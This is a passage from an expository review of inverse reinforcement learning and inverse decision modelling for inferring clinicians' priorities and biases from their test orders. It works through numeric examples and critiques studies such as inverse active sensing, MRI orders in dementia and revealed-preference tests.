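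The optimal agent stops testing once it is sure enough of one disease, and how sure it needs to be depends on the weights. When the doctor stops, she should diagnose the lethal disease if its probability is above 25%, because the weighted risks of the two possible errors are equal at that point (0.25 × 30 = 0.75 × 10). When Jarrett and van der Schaar lowered all the cost weights together in a simulated problem with four diseases, the optimal agent began to double-check results before moving on to more specific tests.

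### From choices back to weights

Inverse optimisation is the general name for inferring what someone is optimising from the solutions they choose. For example, an analyst might use the routes drivers take through a city to infer how much they want to avoid each road. The drivers respond to changing conditions, such as where they start, while their aversion to each road stays fixed. In inverse active sensing, the changing conditions are the patient's initial probabilities and test results, the response is the sequence of tests and the diagnosis, and the weights stay fixed.

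The analyst first goes through each patient's record, updating the probability of each disease after every test. Jarrett and van der Schaar use these probabilities as a compact description of the situation in which the doctor made each choice. They stress that they don't assume real doctors calculate them.

Next, the analyst tries out a set of weights. For each moment in the record, he works out the expected loss from every test the doctor could have ordered and every diagnosis she could have given. To do this, he needs a criterion, or an assumption about how she chooses. Under the optimal criterion, she takes all future tests into account. Under greedy look-ahead, she considers only one more test and assumes she will diagnose straight afterwards. Under the information-maximising criterion, she orders the test she expects to reduce her uncertainty the most. The method also works with rulebooks,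 such as the scoring schemes that hospitals and recruiters often use, if the analyst can write them as scores for each action.

He then turns the scores into probabilities with the noisy-optimality formula. With ρ = 1 and one test allowed, the doctor in the example orders the blood test for 57% of such patients and the scan for 34%. She immediately diagnoses 8% with the mild disease and 1% with the lethal one. If her deadline weight for the lethal disease were 20, she would order the blood test for only 41%. A single order for the blood test is therefore 1.4 times as likely with a weight of 40 as with a weight of 20. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of all the choices in the record, so evidence from a hundred patients who split in the proportions above would favour a weight of 40 over one of 20 by more than 2,000 to 1.

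Finally, he combines these probabilities with a prior over the weights and ρ, and over the criteria too if he wants to compare them. There are too many combinations of weights to try them all, so Jarrett and van der Schaar use a random walk. At each step, the program proposes a small change to the weights or to ρ. It accepts the change if the new combination is more probable given the record. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new combination's probability to the old one's. In the long run, the walk visits each combination in proportion to its probability.

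### Why a single estimate is not enough

The evidence of 2,000 to 1 is less decisive than it looks, because a doctor with different priorities would treat these patients in exactly the same way. This second doctor has a deadline weight of 20 for the lethal disease, half the first doctor's, but gives the cost of tests twice as much weight. Halving the deadline weight lowers the expected loss by 1 for the scan and 0.2 for the blood test, and doubling the cost weight adds the same amounts back.

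An analyst who reported only the best-fitting weights would have to pick one of these doctors arbitrarily. The distribution shows that the record is compatible with both, and that a higher deadline weight goes with a lower cost weight. This matters more here than when an engineer infers a reward function to build a machine that acts well. The engineer may accept any reward function that produces good behaviour, but Jarrett and van der Schaar want to understand the agent, so they want the whole range of priorities that could explain what it did.

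More varied patients would narrow the range. If the lethal disease had a starting probability of 40%, the first doctor would order the scan for 14% of patients and the second for 28%. Jarrett and van der Schaar warn that giving every patient the same starting probabilities may leave too little variation to estimate the weights. In their simulations, they varied the starting probabilities at random. For real patients, they suggest taking these probabilities from existing risk models, such as those that predict lung or breast cancer from age, smoking and family history.

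### Simulated doctors

Jarrett and van der Schaar tested the method on three simulated problems. In each, the agents were noisy, with ρ = 10, and the analysis treated all weights between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. Weights varied in steps of 0.05, so one nonzero weight could be at most 20 times another.

The first problem was testing patients before surgery for other conditions that might complicate it. Overlooking such a condition should matter more than a false alarm, and the simulated doctor gave these errors accuracy weights of 0.75 and 0.25. From 300 episodes, the method recovered weights close to the true ones, and the most probable weights matched them. This checks that the method works when its assumptions are true, since the doctor made choices in the way the analysis assumed. Both true weights were also among the values the analysis considered.

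In the second problem, one hospital secretly favoured one of two tests for the same disease, while the rest of its network did not. Jarrett and van der Schaar simulated 300 episodes from the hospital and 1,000 from the network. They found a clearly lower cost weight for the favoured test at the hospital, and roughly equal weights for the two tests across the network. They intend this kind of comparison to be used for detecting prescription bias.

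The third agent used greedy look-ahead, with an extra threshold for each disease that set how readily it stopped and diagnosed that disease. Jarrett and van der Schaar asked what an optimal agent would have to prioritise to behave most like this one. Asking instead which criterion best described the agent would have identified it as greedy. From 300 episodes, they found that a lower threshold for the first disease corresponded to a higher accuracy weight for it. If doctors agree that the first disease is more important to catch, this agent's effective priorities are in the right order.

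### Looking for the same thing in hospital records

Jarrett and van der Schaar used no real clinical records. They later worked with Hüyük on a study of real decisions about MRI scans, using a model that also allows for biased beliefs. Economists have studied real test orders by comparing them with patients' outcomes.

In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) inferred doctors' priorities from the records of intensive-care patients in Boston, 4,488 with dangerously low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. Their aim was the same as that of inverse active sensing, but they studied treatments instead of tests and used a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. They grouped the patients' vital signs and laboratory results into 200 states for each condition and inferred how much doctors seemed to value getting a patient into each state.

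Bovenzi and colleagues worried that bad decisions in the records would distort the inferred rewards. So they inferred the rewards once, scored each patient's treatment by how far it fell short of the best treatment under those rewards, removed the worst-scoring half, and inferred the rewards again from the rest. For low blood pressure, the second set of rewards put a larger penalty on states with signs of severe liver damage, which seems sensible.

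The sepsis results are harder to interpret as priorities. After the pruning, patients in all 25 of the highest-reward states were breathing pure oxygen. Doctors usually give pure oxygen only to people who are very ill, so they were probably not trying to get patients into that condition. The rewards may instead reflect which patients received which treatments.

The pruning also can't remove a mistake that most doctors make. The first round of inference would count the mistake as part of what doctors want, and the doctors who avoided it would look mistaken. Bovenzi and colleagues found that the policy they inferred after pruning raised the reward for patients with sepsis, significantly more for Black patients than for White patients. This might mean that Black patients received worse care, but the method itself inferred that reward, so the rise doesn't show that anyone's health would have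 improved.

### What an effective priority describes

Jarrett and van der Schaar argue that effective priorities give a common basis for comparing agents, however those agents work internally. They admit that the agent's behaviour can't be too far from the assumed criterion. If an agent picked its tests and diagnoses at random, the weights inferred for it would be meaningless. They expect real behaviour to roughly approximate the optimum, as greedy look-ahead does.

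But a good description of what an agent does with one set of tests may not predict what it does with another. Consider again a doctor who repeats a test that is right 70% of the time, for patients who are equally likely to be ill or healthy. For simplicity, suppose each test adds 1 to her loss, a correct diagnosis adds nothing, and there is no discounting. After one positive result, she is 70% sure that the patient is ill. A second positive would make her 84% sure, while a negative would bring her back to 50%, so neither result would make "healthy" the better diagnosis. If she looks only one test ahead, she stops because another test would add to her loss without any benefit.

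She would stop after the first result even if she considered a wrong diagnosis as bad as the cost of 1,000 tests. An analyst who assumed she was acting optimally would put that figure between 5 and 17 tests. This estimate accurately summarizes how she acts now, but it would give the wrong prediction if the hospital cut the cost of a test to a tenth. The analyst would expect her to keep testing until one diagnosis led by three to five results, but she would still stop after the first result.

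Ahmad, Huang and Yu (2014), in *Cost-sensitive Bayesian control policy in human active sensing*, point out the same flaw in one-step planning. In their model, a one-step planner never looks at the same place twice in a row. The simulated greedy agent's extra stopping parameters can keep it testing longer, but they don't make it plan further ahead. Its effective accuracy weights could therefore be in the right order for one set of tests and still mispredict its behaviour with another.

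Eye-movement experiments give some idea of how closely people approximate the optimum, because each glance is a kind of test. Ahmad and colleagues asked 11 students to find a patch of dots moving in a given direction among three patches. Sometimes the target was three times as likely to be in one place, and nine times as likely to be in another, as in the third. They modelled the students as minimising a weighted sum of time, eye movements and errors, which is close to the loss in inverse active sensing. This model matched the students' searches better than one that only maximised information, including their tendency to favour the most likely place. Maximising information also doesn't determine when to stop searching, so Ahmad and colleagues had to add a stopping rule to that model.

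Morvan and Maloney (2012), in *Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets*, got a less encouraging result. In their task, the best place to look changed abruptly once the objects were far enough apart or large enough, but none of their observers changed strategy. Weights fitted to people's choices on one side of that point could have described those choices well but failed on the other side, as they do for the greedy doctor.

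Neither experiment involved doctors, and people may plan a series of medical tests more carefully than a series of glances. Both results can also be right, because a model that includes costs can be better than its rivals and still be wrong about how people adapt. An analyst who wants to predict from effective priorities should therefore check them on patients, prices or tests that differ from those used to fit them.

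### When a false belief looks like a low cost

Suppose the doctor who can order either a blood test or a scan believes the scan is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. She then expects wrong diagnoses after a scan to cause an average loss of 0.6, when the true average is 1.2. She counts the scan's full cost of 1, but she orders it as often as a doctor who knows its true accuracy and counts a cost of only 0.4.

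An analyst using inverse active sensing would assume that the doctor knows the scan's accuracy. Holding the other weights fixed, the analyst would report a low cost weight for the scan, and would report the same if the hospital earned money from each scan. The simulated hospital that favoured one test had a low cost weight for it because Jarrett and van der Schaar assigned that weight. At a real hospital, the same finding could mean that the doctors overrate the test, have more practice reading it or are paid to order it.

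The error may be detectable in the data. Among patients with a 40% chance of the lethal disease, the doctor's false belief would make the scan's apparent cost 0.27 instead of 0.4, because more is at stake in the diagnosis. If a test's apparent cost falls as the stakes rise, the analyst has reason to suspect that the agent overrates the test. But he would have to look for this pattern, since a model with one fixed cost weight per test would average over it.

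In *Active sensing in the categorization of visual patterns*, people who had to classify a pattern by choosing where to look did better when an algorithm chose for them. According to the paper, this was largely because of biased prior beliefs, noisy perception and inaccurate eye movements, and much less because they chose badly. They were about 70% as efficient as an ideal observer with the same limitations. An analyst who assumed accurate beliefs and perception might have attributed the whole shortfall to what these people cared about.

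### Testing whether any costs fit

Inverse active sensing always returns some weights, even for an agent that chooses at random. Economists can first check whether any utility function could explain a set of choices. Suppose that one week apples cost $2 and pears $1, and a shopper buys four apples and one pear. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys one apple and four pears. Each time she spends $9, when she could have bought the other week's basket for $6. If she always wants more fruit, no utility function can explain both purchases, because each basket would have to be better than the other.

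Krishnamurthy (2025) explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* how Afriat's theorem turns this idea into a complete test. Some utility function explains all of a shopper's purchases if and only if they contain no such cycle, however long. When there is no cycle, the theorem also shows how to construct a family of utility functions that explain the purchases.

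Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar test to agents that gather evidence and then stop. They need to observe the agent in at least two environments where its final decisions have different stakes, but where the tests have the same accuracy and cost. Suppose a doctor works in a clinic, on a ward and in intensive care, that she repeats a single test in all three, and that she minds both kinds of wrong diagnosis equally. An analyst knows these figures:

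| | Average number of tests | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 1 | 20% |
| Ward | 2.94 | 5.9% |
| Intensive care | 4.85 | 1.5% |

If the doctor used her ward strategy in the clinic, she would run 1.94 more tests per patient and her error rate would fall by 14.1 percentage points. Since she doesn't, avoiding an error in the clinic must be worth no more to her than 1.94 / 0.141, or about 14 tests. By the same reasoning, avoiding an error is worth between 14 and 44 tests to her on the ward, and at least 44 in intensive care. The analyst gets a range for each place instead of one number, and each new environment can narrow the ranges.

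The doctor can also fail the test, for example by running more tests and making more errors on the ward than in the clinic. She would then do better on both counts by using her clinic strategy on the ward, so no positive penalty for errors could explain why she doesn't. The analyst would know that his model of her was wrong, which he would not have learned from inverse active sensing.

In general, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy check two sets of inequalities. The first set holds if the agent could not do better by always replacing one final decision with another, such as diagnosing "healthy" whenever it now diagnoses "ill". The second holds if it could not do better by swapping its strategies between environments. The agent passes if and only if some assignment of costs satisfies all the inequalities, and the result is every assignment that does. They have a similar test for an agent that chooses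 where to search, which uses only how often the agent looks in each place to infer the cost of each look.

Jarrett and van der Schaar's inverse active sensing requires each test's accuracy, the results the agent saw, and the deadline risks. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's approach requires none of these, but it does require the truth in each case, such as which disease the patient had. A hospital often learns this only later, and for some patients it never does. It may also have trouble finding environments that differ only in their stakes.

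They tested the method on simulated agents. With three environments and 100,000 trials, the agent's true costs lay within the set they inferred, as expected from their theorem. They also reduced the set to a single estimate in a simulation with 100 environments and four hypotheses, and came within about 4% of the true costs. But they got that figure by trying many values of a tuning parameter and reporting the one that came closest to the true costs, which nobody could do with a real agent whose costs are unknown.

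Krishnamurthy has since argued that a single estimate of a utility function "is not useful", because any rescaling that preserves the order of a shopper's preferences predicts the same purchases. This argument is weaker for the doctor, because a loss of 20 tests and a loss of 40 imply different trade-offs between accuracy and testing. The better reason to report a range for her is that the records don't narrow it further.

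Passing the test is also weaker evidence of optimality than it sounds, because the test compares the agent only with its own strategies in other environments. Suppose the doctor threw away the result of every second test. She would run twice as many tests everywhere and make the same number of errors. She would still pass, because she is equally wasteful in all three places, and the analyst would double his estimates of what an error costs her, to 28 and 88 tests. In the most general version of the method, where the analyst doesn't know how many tests the agent ran, every agent passes if he allows for the possibility that it finds all outcomes equally bad. Such an agent is close to the indifferent planner of Armstrong and Mindermann. The analyst has to rule it out by assumption, and the version for diagnosis does so by requiring errors to cost something and correct diagnoses to cost nothing.

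The records of a doctor with false beliefs can also pass the analyst's test. The table describes a doctor whose test is 80% accurate, and who waits for a lead of one result in the clinic, two on the ward and three in intensive care. She would choose the same leads if she wrongly believed the test was 90% accurate and considered an error as bad as 10 extra tests in the clinic, 100 on the ward and 200 in intensive care. Her records would still satisfy every inequality, but the analyst would report that she considers an error on the ward at most as bad as 44 extra tests, instead of 100.

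## Separating priorities from biased beliefs and limited capacity

The doctors described earlier stop testing once one diagnosis leads by two results. An analyst who assumed they knew the test's accuracy could use this rule to infer an effective loss for a wrong diagnosis. Another analyst could instead assume the optimal doctor's payoffs and infer how accurate the doctors must think the test is. He would find that they behave as if it were between about 75% and 96% accurate. Cole's belief does fall in that range, but Allen and Brook know the true accuracy is 70%.

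### Choosing what to fix

Jarrett and colleagues' inverse decision modelling lets the analyst choose which influences on an agent's behaviour to set and which to infer. He writes down a planner with parameters for everything he thinks might shape the behaviour, such as the agent's rewards, its beliefs, how heavily it discounts the future and how much information it can process. He sets some of these parameters as a normative standard. To infer the rest, he runs the planner with many candidate values and keeps those that produce behaviour closest to the agent's.

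The result is a projection, which replaces the observed behaviour with the nearest behaviour the model can produce. Dunn stops at a lead of two because she learned to in medical school. But an analyst who lets only the assumed accuracy of the test vary will report that she behaves as if it were 75% to 96% accurate, since nothing else in his model could make her stop there.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning is the special case in which the analyst infers only the reward, meaning what a rational agent would have to want to behave as observed. The analyst can instead fix the reward at what the agent ought to pursue and infer how the agent falls short. Jarrett and colleagues argue that people who study medical practice often want to know how clinicians fall short. These researchers can usually make rough estimates of the benefits and harms of right and wrong diagnoses, and they couldn't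 learn from an inferred reward whether a clinician overreacts to evidence or sticks rigidly to a routine.

An analyst who infers beliefs instead of values can make the opposite mistake. He misjudged Cole's values because he assumed Cole's beliefs were accurate. If he wrongly assumes that Allen has the standard payoffs, he will mistakenly conclude that she overrates the test. Her hospital might then show her accuracy figures that she already knows.

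Jarrett and colleagues describe the fixed parameters as the investigator's specifications, not assumptions about the agent, and they offer their results as "as if" interpretations. Allen does behave as if she overrated the test, so that description of her is correct, but concluding that she is biased also requires the standard to match what she is trying to achieve. They also say the analyst should check that the model predicts the agent's choices about as well as an unrestricted imitation of them.

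### Three limits on a diagnostician

Their main example, inverse bounded rational control, models an agent that does as well as it can within certain limits. These limits can distort the agent's beliefs as well as its actions, whereas noisy optimality assumes that the agent evaluates its options correctly and makes errors only when it acts.

Flexibility, or 1/α, is how readily the agent departs from its default behaviour to get something better:

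P(action) ∝ default probability of the action × exp(value of the action / α)

If all the default probabilities are equal, this has the same form as the noisy-optimality formula, with ρ = 1/α. The defaults could instead come from a clinical guideline. Suppose a doctor scans 20% of patients by default, and a scan is worth 1 unit more to her than stopping without one. She scans 22% of patients with α = 10, 40% with α = 1, and almost all of them with α = 0.1.

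Optimism, or 1/β, is how far the agent favours whatever picture of the world would make it better off:

weight on a model of the world ∝ neutral probability of the model × exp(value if the model is true / β)

Suppose the neutral view is that a test is equally likely to be 60%, 70% or 80% accurate, and that running it would be worth 2, 3 or 4 units respectively. With β = 1.25, the doctor gives the 80% figure a weight of 61%. If she initially thought two diagnoses equally likely, a positive result would make her 75% sure instead of the 70% implied by the neutral view. With β = 1,000, she weights the three figures almost equally. A negative β would make her pessimistic, so she would give the 60% figure the most weight.

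Adaptivity, or 1/η, is how well the agent tolerates surprise. The model penalises the agent for each change in its beliefs, with a larger penalty for more surprising changes, and multiplies the penalty by η. A doctor with a large η reads every result correctly but dislikes having her mind changed, so she prefers to diagnose early. With a negative η, she would enjoy surprises and might keep testing to get them.

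Adaptivity shows that a bias can be hard to distinguish from a preference. A doctor with low adaptivity acts much like Brook, who minds each test more than she should by the standard. Jarrett and colleagues treat that doctor's dislike of surprise as a limit on processing information, but someone else could treat surprise as one of the things she prefers to avoid.

### Two reasons for diagnosing too early

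Jarrett and colleagues tested the method on the simulated diagnosis task with the standard payoffs, comparing an optimistic agent (β = 1.25, η = 0.001) with a non-adaptive one (β = 1,000, η = 75). Both tended to diagnose after two positive results, whereas a neutral and adaptive agent would have waited for a third. The optimistic agent overreacted to the evidence, while the non-adaptive agent interpreted it correctly but needed less of it to make a diagnosis.

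They first applied standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the agent has accurate beliefs and no capacity limits. The specified ratio of the payoff for a wrong diagnosis to that for a correct one was −36 to 10, or −3.60. The method estimated this ratio as −2.70 ± 0.31 for the optimist and −2.60 ± 0.29 for the non-adaptive agent. Both agents therefore appeared to care less about errors than specified, and the estimates are too close together to show that the agents stopped early for different reasons.

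Inverse bounded rational control did tell them apart. With the payoffs fixed, it used 1,000 simulated patients to find which combinations of β and η made each agent's choices likely, and correctly identified optimism in one agent and low adaptivity in the other. In a separate test, it distinguished between agents with three different levels of flexibility.

This is consistent with the earlier result that no number of patients can distinguish Cole from Brook, because the optimist's error can affect its choices in ways that Cole's simpler error does not. Cole always assumes the same accuracy, so a positive and a negative result cancel exactly. The optimist weights the different models of the test according to its current beliefs, so opposite results need not cancel, and their order can affect when it stops.

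The test was also easy, because the simulated agents had exactly the kinds of limits that the analysis allowed for, and the analysis used their true payoffs. The test included no agent like Allen, who has accurate beliefs and no limits but loses less from errors. The model could only have accounted for her early diagnoses through optimism, low adaptivity or both.

### MRI orders for dementia

Jarrett and colleagues then applied the method to real records of 1,737 patients in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a study with visits every six months. They dropped patients with no result on a standard dementia rating and cut each record off at the first missed visit. This left 1,626 patients, with a median of three consecutive visits each.

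At each visit, the clinician in the model decides whether to order an MRI scan to measure the size of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The patient may be normal, mildly impaired or demented. The clinician loses 1 unit for each scan and gains 2.5 once she is more than 90% sure of the patient's state. The neutral view of how the disease progresses and what the tests show came from a statistical model fitted to the same records.

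The estimated β was 3.86 for all patients together. It was much higher, meaning less optimism, for three groups that Jarrett and colleagues singled out: women, patients over 75, and carriers of ApoE4, a genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. The last column below, calculated from the formula for optimism, gives the extra weight a clinician puts on one model of the world over an equally plausible one in which she would be worse off by the cost of one scan.

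| Patients | β | Optimism (1/β) | Extra weight on the more favourable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.86 | 0.2591 | 30% |
| ApoE4 carriers | 601.74 | 0.0017 | 0.17% |
| Women | 920.70 | 0.0011 | 0.11% |
| Over 75 | 2,265.30 | 0.0004 | 0.04% |

The three groups have very different values of β, but the clinicians in all three are almost exactly neutral. In the simulation, Jarrett and colleagues had used a β of 1,000 to represent a neutral agent. A few thousand visits probably could not distinguish an extra weight of 0.17% from one of 0.04%, so the ranking of the three groups probably means nothing.

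The study reports no margin of error for any of the four figures, although it calls the clinicians "significantly less optimistic" about the three groups. The method should have produced margins, because it samples the parameters with a random walk, as inverse active sensing does, which gives a distribution for β. The walk changed the logarithm of β by about 0.1 at a time and took 10,000 steps after a warm-up. Where the records can't distinguish one large β from another, β would typically drift by a factor of thousands over that many steps. An estimate such as 2,265.30 could therefore reflect the prior and chance more than what clinicians did. Working with logarithms also restricts β to positive values, so pessimistic clinicians would probably get a very large β too.

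The difference between 3.86 and the other figures is more promising, since a 30% shift in weight could affect many orders. But the study gives no separate figures for men, patients of 75 or under, or people without ApoE4, which are the natural comparisons. The difference is only suggestive without them or a margin of error on the 3.86.

The figures also depend on the payoffs, and Jarrett and colleagues tried only one set. Doubling both payoffs would only double every β, but changing the ratio between them could change the conclusion. Suppose a clinician can order one scan, with a 30% chance of making her more than 90% sure. At a reward of 2.5, the scan is worth 0.3 × 2.5 − 1 = −0.25, so she should not order it. If she orders it anyway, the analyst must infer that she thinks its chance of success is at least 40%. If he had set the reward at 4, the scan would be worth 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 0.2, and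 he could explain her order without inferring a bias.

Comparing groups does not remove the problem, because the analysis uses the same reward for everyone. Suppose clinicians know the chance is 30% for all patients, but value certainty at 4 for younger patients and at 3 for older ones, because it is less likely to change the older patients' treatment. They would order scans only for the younger patients. With the reward fixed at 2.5 for both groups, they would appear optimistic about the younger patients and neutral about the older ones. These people were also in a research study, so some may have had scans only because the protocol called for them. Those orders would not be evidence of the clinicians' beliefs or values.

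Jarrett and colleagues note that the clinicians' attitudes fit medical knowledge of these risk factors. But the reward depends only on scans and certainty, and a clinician gains as much from being sure of dementia as from being sure of normal function. An optimist in this model is therefore someone who expects to become certain after few scans, not someone who expects the patient to stay well. It isn't clear why she should be less optimistic about patients at higher risk, so the fit with medical knowledge offers little reassurance.

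The model with limits passed the check on its predictions. On patients it had not seen, it scored 0.77 on a measure of how well it identified which scans clinicians ordered, and a neural network that imitated the clinicians scored 0.81. A standard inverse reinforcement learning model, which explains the orders by rewards alone, scored 0.78, but its predicted probabilities were less accurate, with a calibration error of 0.23 against 0.16 for the model with limits. This is some evidence for the model with limits, but hardly enough to show that the groups differ in what clinicians believe rather than in what they value.

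### Inferring biases and preferences together

Analysts can try to infer an agent's rewards along with its biases. Evans and colleagues did this for agents that may have false beliefs or discount the future hyperbolically. They distinguished a naive agent, which expects to keep to its current plan, from a sophisticated one, which foresees that it will give in to temptation.

Suppose an agent values a donut at 10 and a meal at a vegetarian cafe at 20, and divides each value by one plus the number of steps away. One donut store is five steps from where the agent starts. The cafe is eight steps away by a route that passes a second donut store after six steps, or nine steps away by a route that avoids that store.

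| Option | Value at the start | Value at the second store's door |
|---|---|---|
| First donut store | 1.7 | |
| Second donut store | 1.4 | 10 |
| Cafe by the short route | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Cafe by the long route | 2.0 | |

The naive agent sets off for the cafe by the short route and ends up in the second donut store. The sophisticated agent predicts that the short route would lead it to a donut worth 1.4, so it takes the long route.

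The naive agent's path is hard to explain without temptation, because an agent that simply wanted a donut would have gone to the first store. With this discounting rule and a donut worth 10, the path fits any cafe value between 15 and 30. If the cafe were worth less, the agent would not have set out for it, and if it were worth more, the agent would have walked past the donuts. But the range depends on how strongly the agent discounts. If it divided values by one plus a fifth of the number of steps, the cafe would have to be worth between 13 and 14. Evans and colleagues therefore report a joint distribution over preferences, beliefs and biases, which shows which preferences go with which biases.

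Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to joint inference. The analysis allows only agents that pursue their rewards with some mixture of noise, false belief and hyperbolic discounting, so it assigns zero probability to agents that do the opposite of what they want. The prior sets how plausible each of the remaining explanations is before the agent acts.

Evans and colleagues compared their model's explanations with people's. They told 120 people that the agent knew the area, and showed them earlier outings that suggested it liked the cafe. These people rated temptation as the best explanation of the naive agent's path. Another 31 people saw a similar path without that background. They more often wrote that the agent preferred the second donut store, or hadn't known that the nearer one was open. People's explanations of similar paths thus depended on what they knew about the agent,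 as the model predicts.

Of 50 people shown the three outings from the first section, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe, close to the model's 59%. The margin of error on the 54% was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. All these comparisons also use human judgement as the standard, and people may share the model's mistakes. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for later work.

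### Inferring how far an agent thinks ahead

An agent may also choose badly because working out the best option takes too much thought. In noisy optimality, the chance of a mistake depends only on how much worse the mistake is, not on how hard it is to spot. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes for the orange star when the route there is easy to find, but settles for the blue one when finding that route takes a longer search, even if the route is not longer. No reward function makes all of its choices optimal, but a limit on how far ahead it looks explains them.

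Jacob and colleagues treat the limit as a budget, the number of planning steps the agent runs before it acts. They infer the budget and the rewards together. This would normally require planning separately for every possible budget, so they use planning methods that improve an answer step by step. Running such a method for 20 steps also produces the answers for every smaller budget.

They tested this on simulated agents searching a maze with five exits, each with its own reward. Each agent had a planning budget of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly, whereas the noise levels estimated with a noisy-optimality model did not differ clearly between the agents. The budget model also correctly predicted 44% of moves in new positions, compared with 20% for the noisy-optimality model. The latter is a weak baseline, since guessing one of the four directions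 at random would be right 25% of the time.

Because the inferred budgets were nearly right, Jacob and colleagues attribute the wrong predictions entirely to errors in the inferred rewards. So even when simulated agents planned exactly as the model assumed, the method recovered how far ahead they looked much more accurately than it recovered their priorities.

Inferring a budget can still prevent a false conclusion about priorities. The doctor from the previous section looks only one test ahead and always stops after the first result. An analyst who assumed optimal planning put her loss from a wrong diagnosis at between 5 and 17 tests. If he knew that she looked only one test ahead, he would correctly conclude that the loss was at least 5 tests, because she ran the first one, and that her choices put no upper limit on it.

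But he would need evidence of her budget, which these patients alone don't provide. One way to get it is to vary how much planning a problem needs while keeping the stakes the same, as in the maze with the two stars. Another is to study tasks in which everyone has the same goal. Jacob and colleagues did this with human chess games, and with 948 games in which a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. In the colour game, the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will understand or choose a word. The inferred budgets were correlated with measures of players' skill and task difficulty, which suggests that they reflect something real about the players.

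Memory can be limited too. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models an agent that acts sensibly on beliefs formed from a faulty memory. After each action, the observer updates its estimates of how limited the memory is and what the agent currently remembers.

### When somebody else has set the goal

Fixing the reward is easiest to defend when somebody has told the agent what to do. In *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) used a test for dementia and milder cognitive impairment in which older adults in Hong Kong describe how they would walk through a supermarket to buy the ingredients for a dish. Partway through, the examiner adds a bakery item to the task. Kang and colleagues used a language model to turn each transcript into a series of moves and purchases, and analysed 400 of these series.

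Their factorised inverse decision model uses the same goal and rewards for everyone and infers five numbers for each person. One is sensitivity to the value of actions, which is the ρ of noisy optimality. The other four describe effort by how long the person speaks, how many characters the transcript of their speech contains, how many exchanges with the examiner they need and how long they pause. The model measures effort relative to what is normal for describing the same number of moves, so a long route doesn't by itself count as high effort. Two people who take the same route can have the same sensitivity but very different effort scores.

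To check that the method could separate these qualities, Kang and colleagues simulated shoppers and varied each quality independently. Each time, the estimate of that quality changed substantially and the others barely changed. The model's estimates also almost always distinguished two simulated groups that differed in sensitivity and effort but had the same averages for measures such as total speaking time.

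For the real participants, Kang and colleagues also checked the five numbers against information from outside the model. The MRI study had no such check. They used the numbers to predict who had a cognitive impairment, which they had not taken into account when estimating the numbers. In 68 people held back for testing, the predictions rated an impaired person as more likely to be impaired than an unimpaired one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Simple statistics about the route did equally well. Adding the five numbers to those statistics raised the figure to 69%, and adding them to a language model's representation of what people said raised it from 70% to 76%. These gains are encouraging, but with only 68 people and no margins of error, they could be partly luck.

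Impairment can be predicted without knowing why someone chose badly, and a single sensitivity score can't reveal the reason. One participant with dementia walked past the meat section without buying the meat, and another with mild impairment took wrong turns and had to backtrack. Both count as insensitive to value under the model, although one may have forgotten an item and the other lost their way. A healthy shopper who deliberately took a longer, familiar route would count as insensitive too. The examiner set the shopping list, but Kang and colleagues set the penalty for a step at 0.02 and the reward for an item at 1, and a shopper who weighs walking against buying differently would look less capable than they are.

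## Using outcomes to tell mistakes from preferences

In the MRI study, Jarrett and colleagues had to decide what clinicians ought to value before calling anything a bias. An analyst who knows what the tests found, or what happened to the patients later, can instead compare a doctor's choices with the patients' actual risks. A doctor who tests only high-risk patients has a high threshold for testing, which is evidence about her priorities. A doctor who tests low-risk patients but not others at higher risk may be misjudging the risks.

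Suppose three emergency doctors look for blood clots in the lungs. Each sees 1,000 patients with a history of cancer and 1,000 with chronic lung disease. Among each doctor's cancer patients, 50 have severe symptoms and a 15% risk of a clot, and 50 have mild symptoms and an 8% risk. Among the lung disease patients, 20 have severe symptoms and a 15% risk, and 100 have mild symptoms and a 3% risk. The rest have no symptoms and practically no risk.

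Dr Ellis tests only patients with severe symptoms. Dr Ford tests patients with severe symptoms and lung patients with mild symptoms. Dr Grant tests everyone with symptoms.

| Doctor | Share of cancer patients tested | Clots found per 100 tests | Share of lung patients tested | Clots found per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis | 5% | 15 | 2% | 15 |
| Ford | 5% | 15 | 12% | 5 |
| Grant | 10% | 11.5 | 12% | 5 |

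Ellis acts as if her threshold were between 8% and 15%, and Grant as if hers were below 3%. No single threshold fits Ford, who tests some patients with a 3% risk but not others with an 8% risk. If she moved 50 tests from the lung patients with mild symptoms to the cancer patients with mild symptoms, those tests would find four clots on average instead of 1.5. She may be underestimating the risk to cancer patients. Or she may think that finding a clot helps them less, which would be a preference and not a mistake.

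The table alone doesn't show that Ford is the inconsistent one. Grant also tests a smaller share of her cancer patients than of her lung patients, and finds more clots per test among the cancer patients. The two doctors differ only in how they treat cancer patients with mild symptoms. Ford doesn't test these patients, so her records don't show how many of them had clots.

### Why hard cases reveal more

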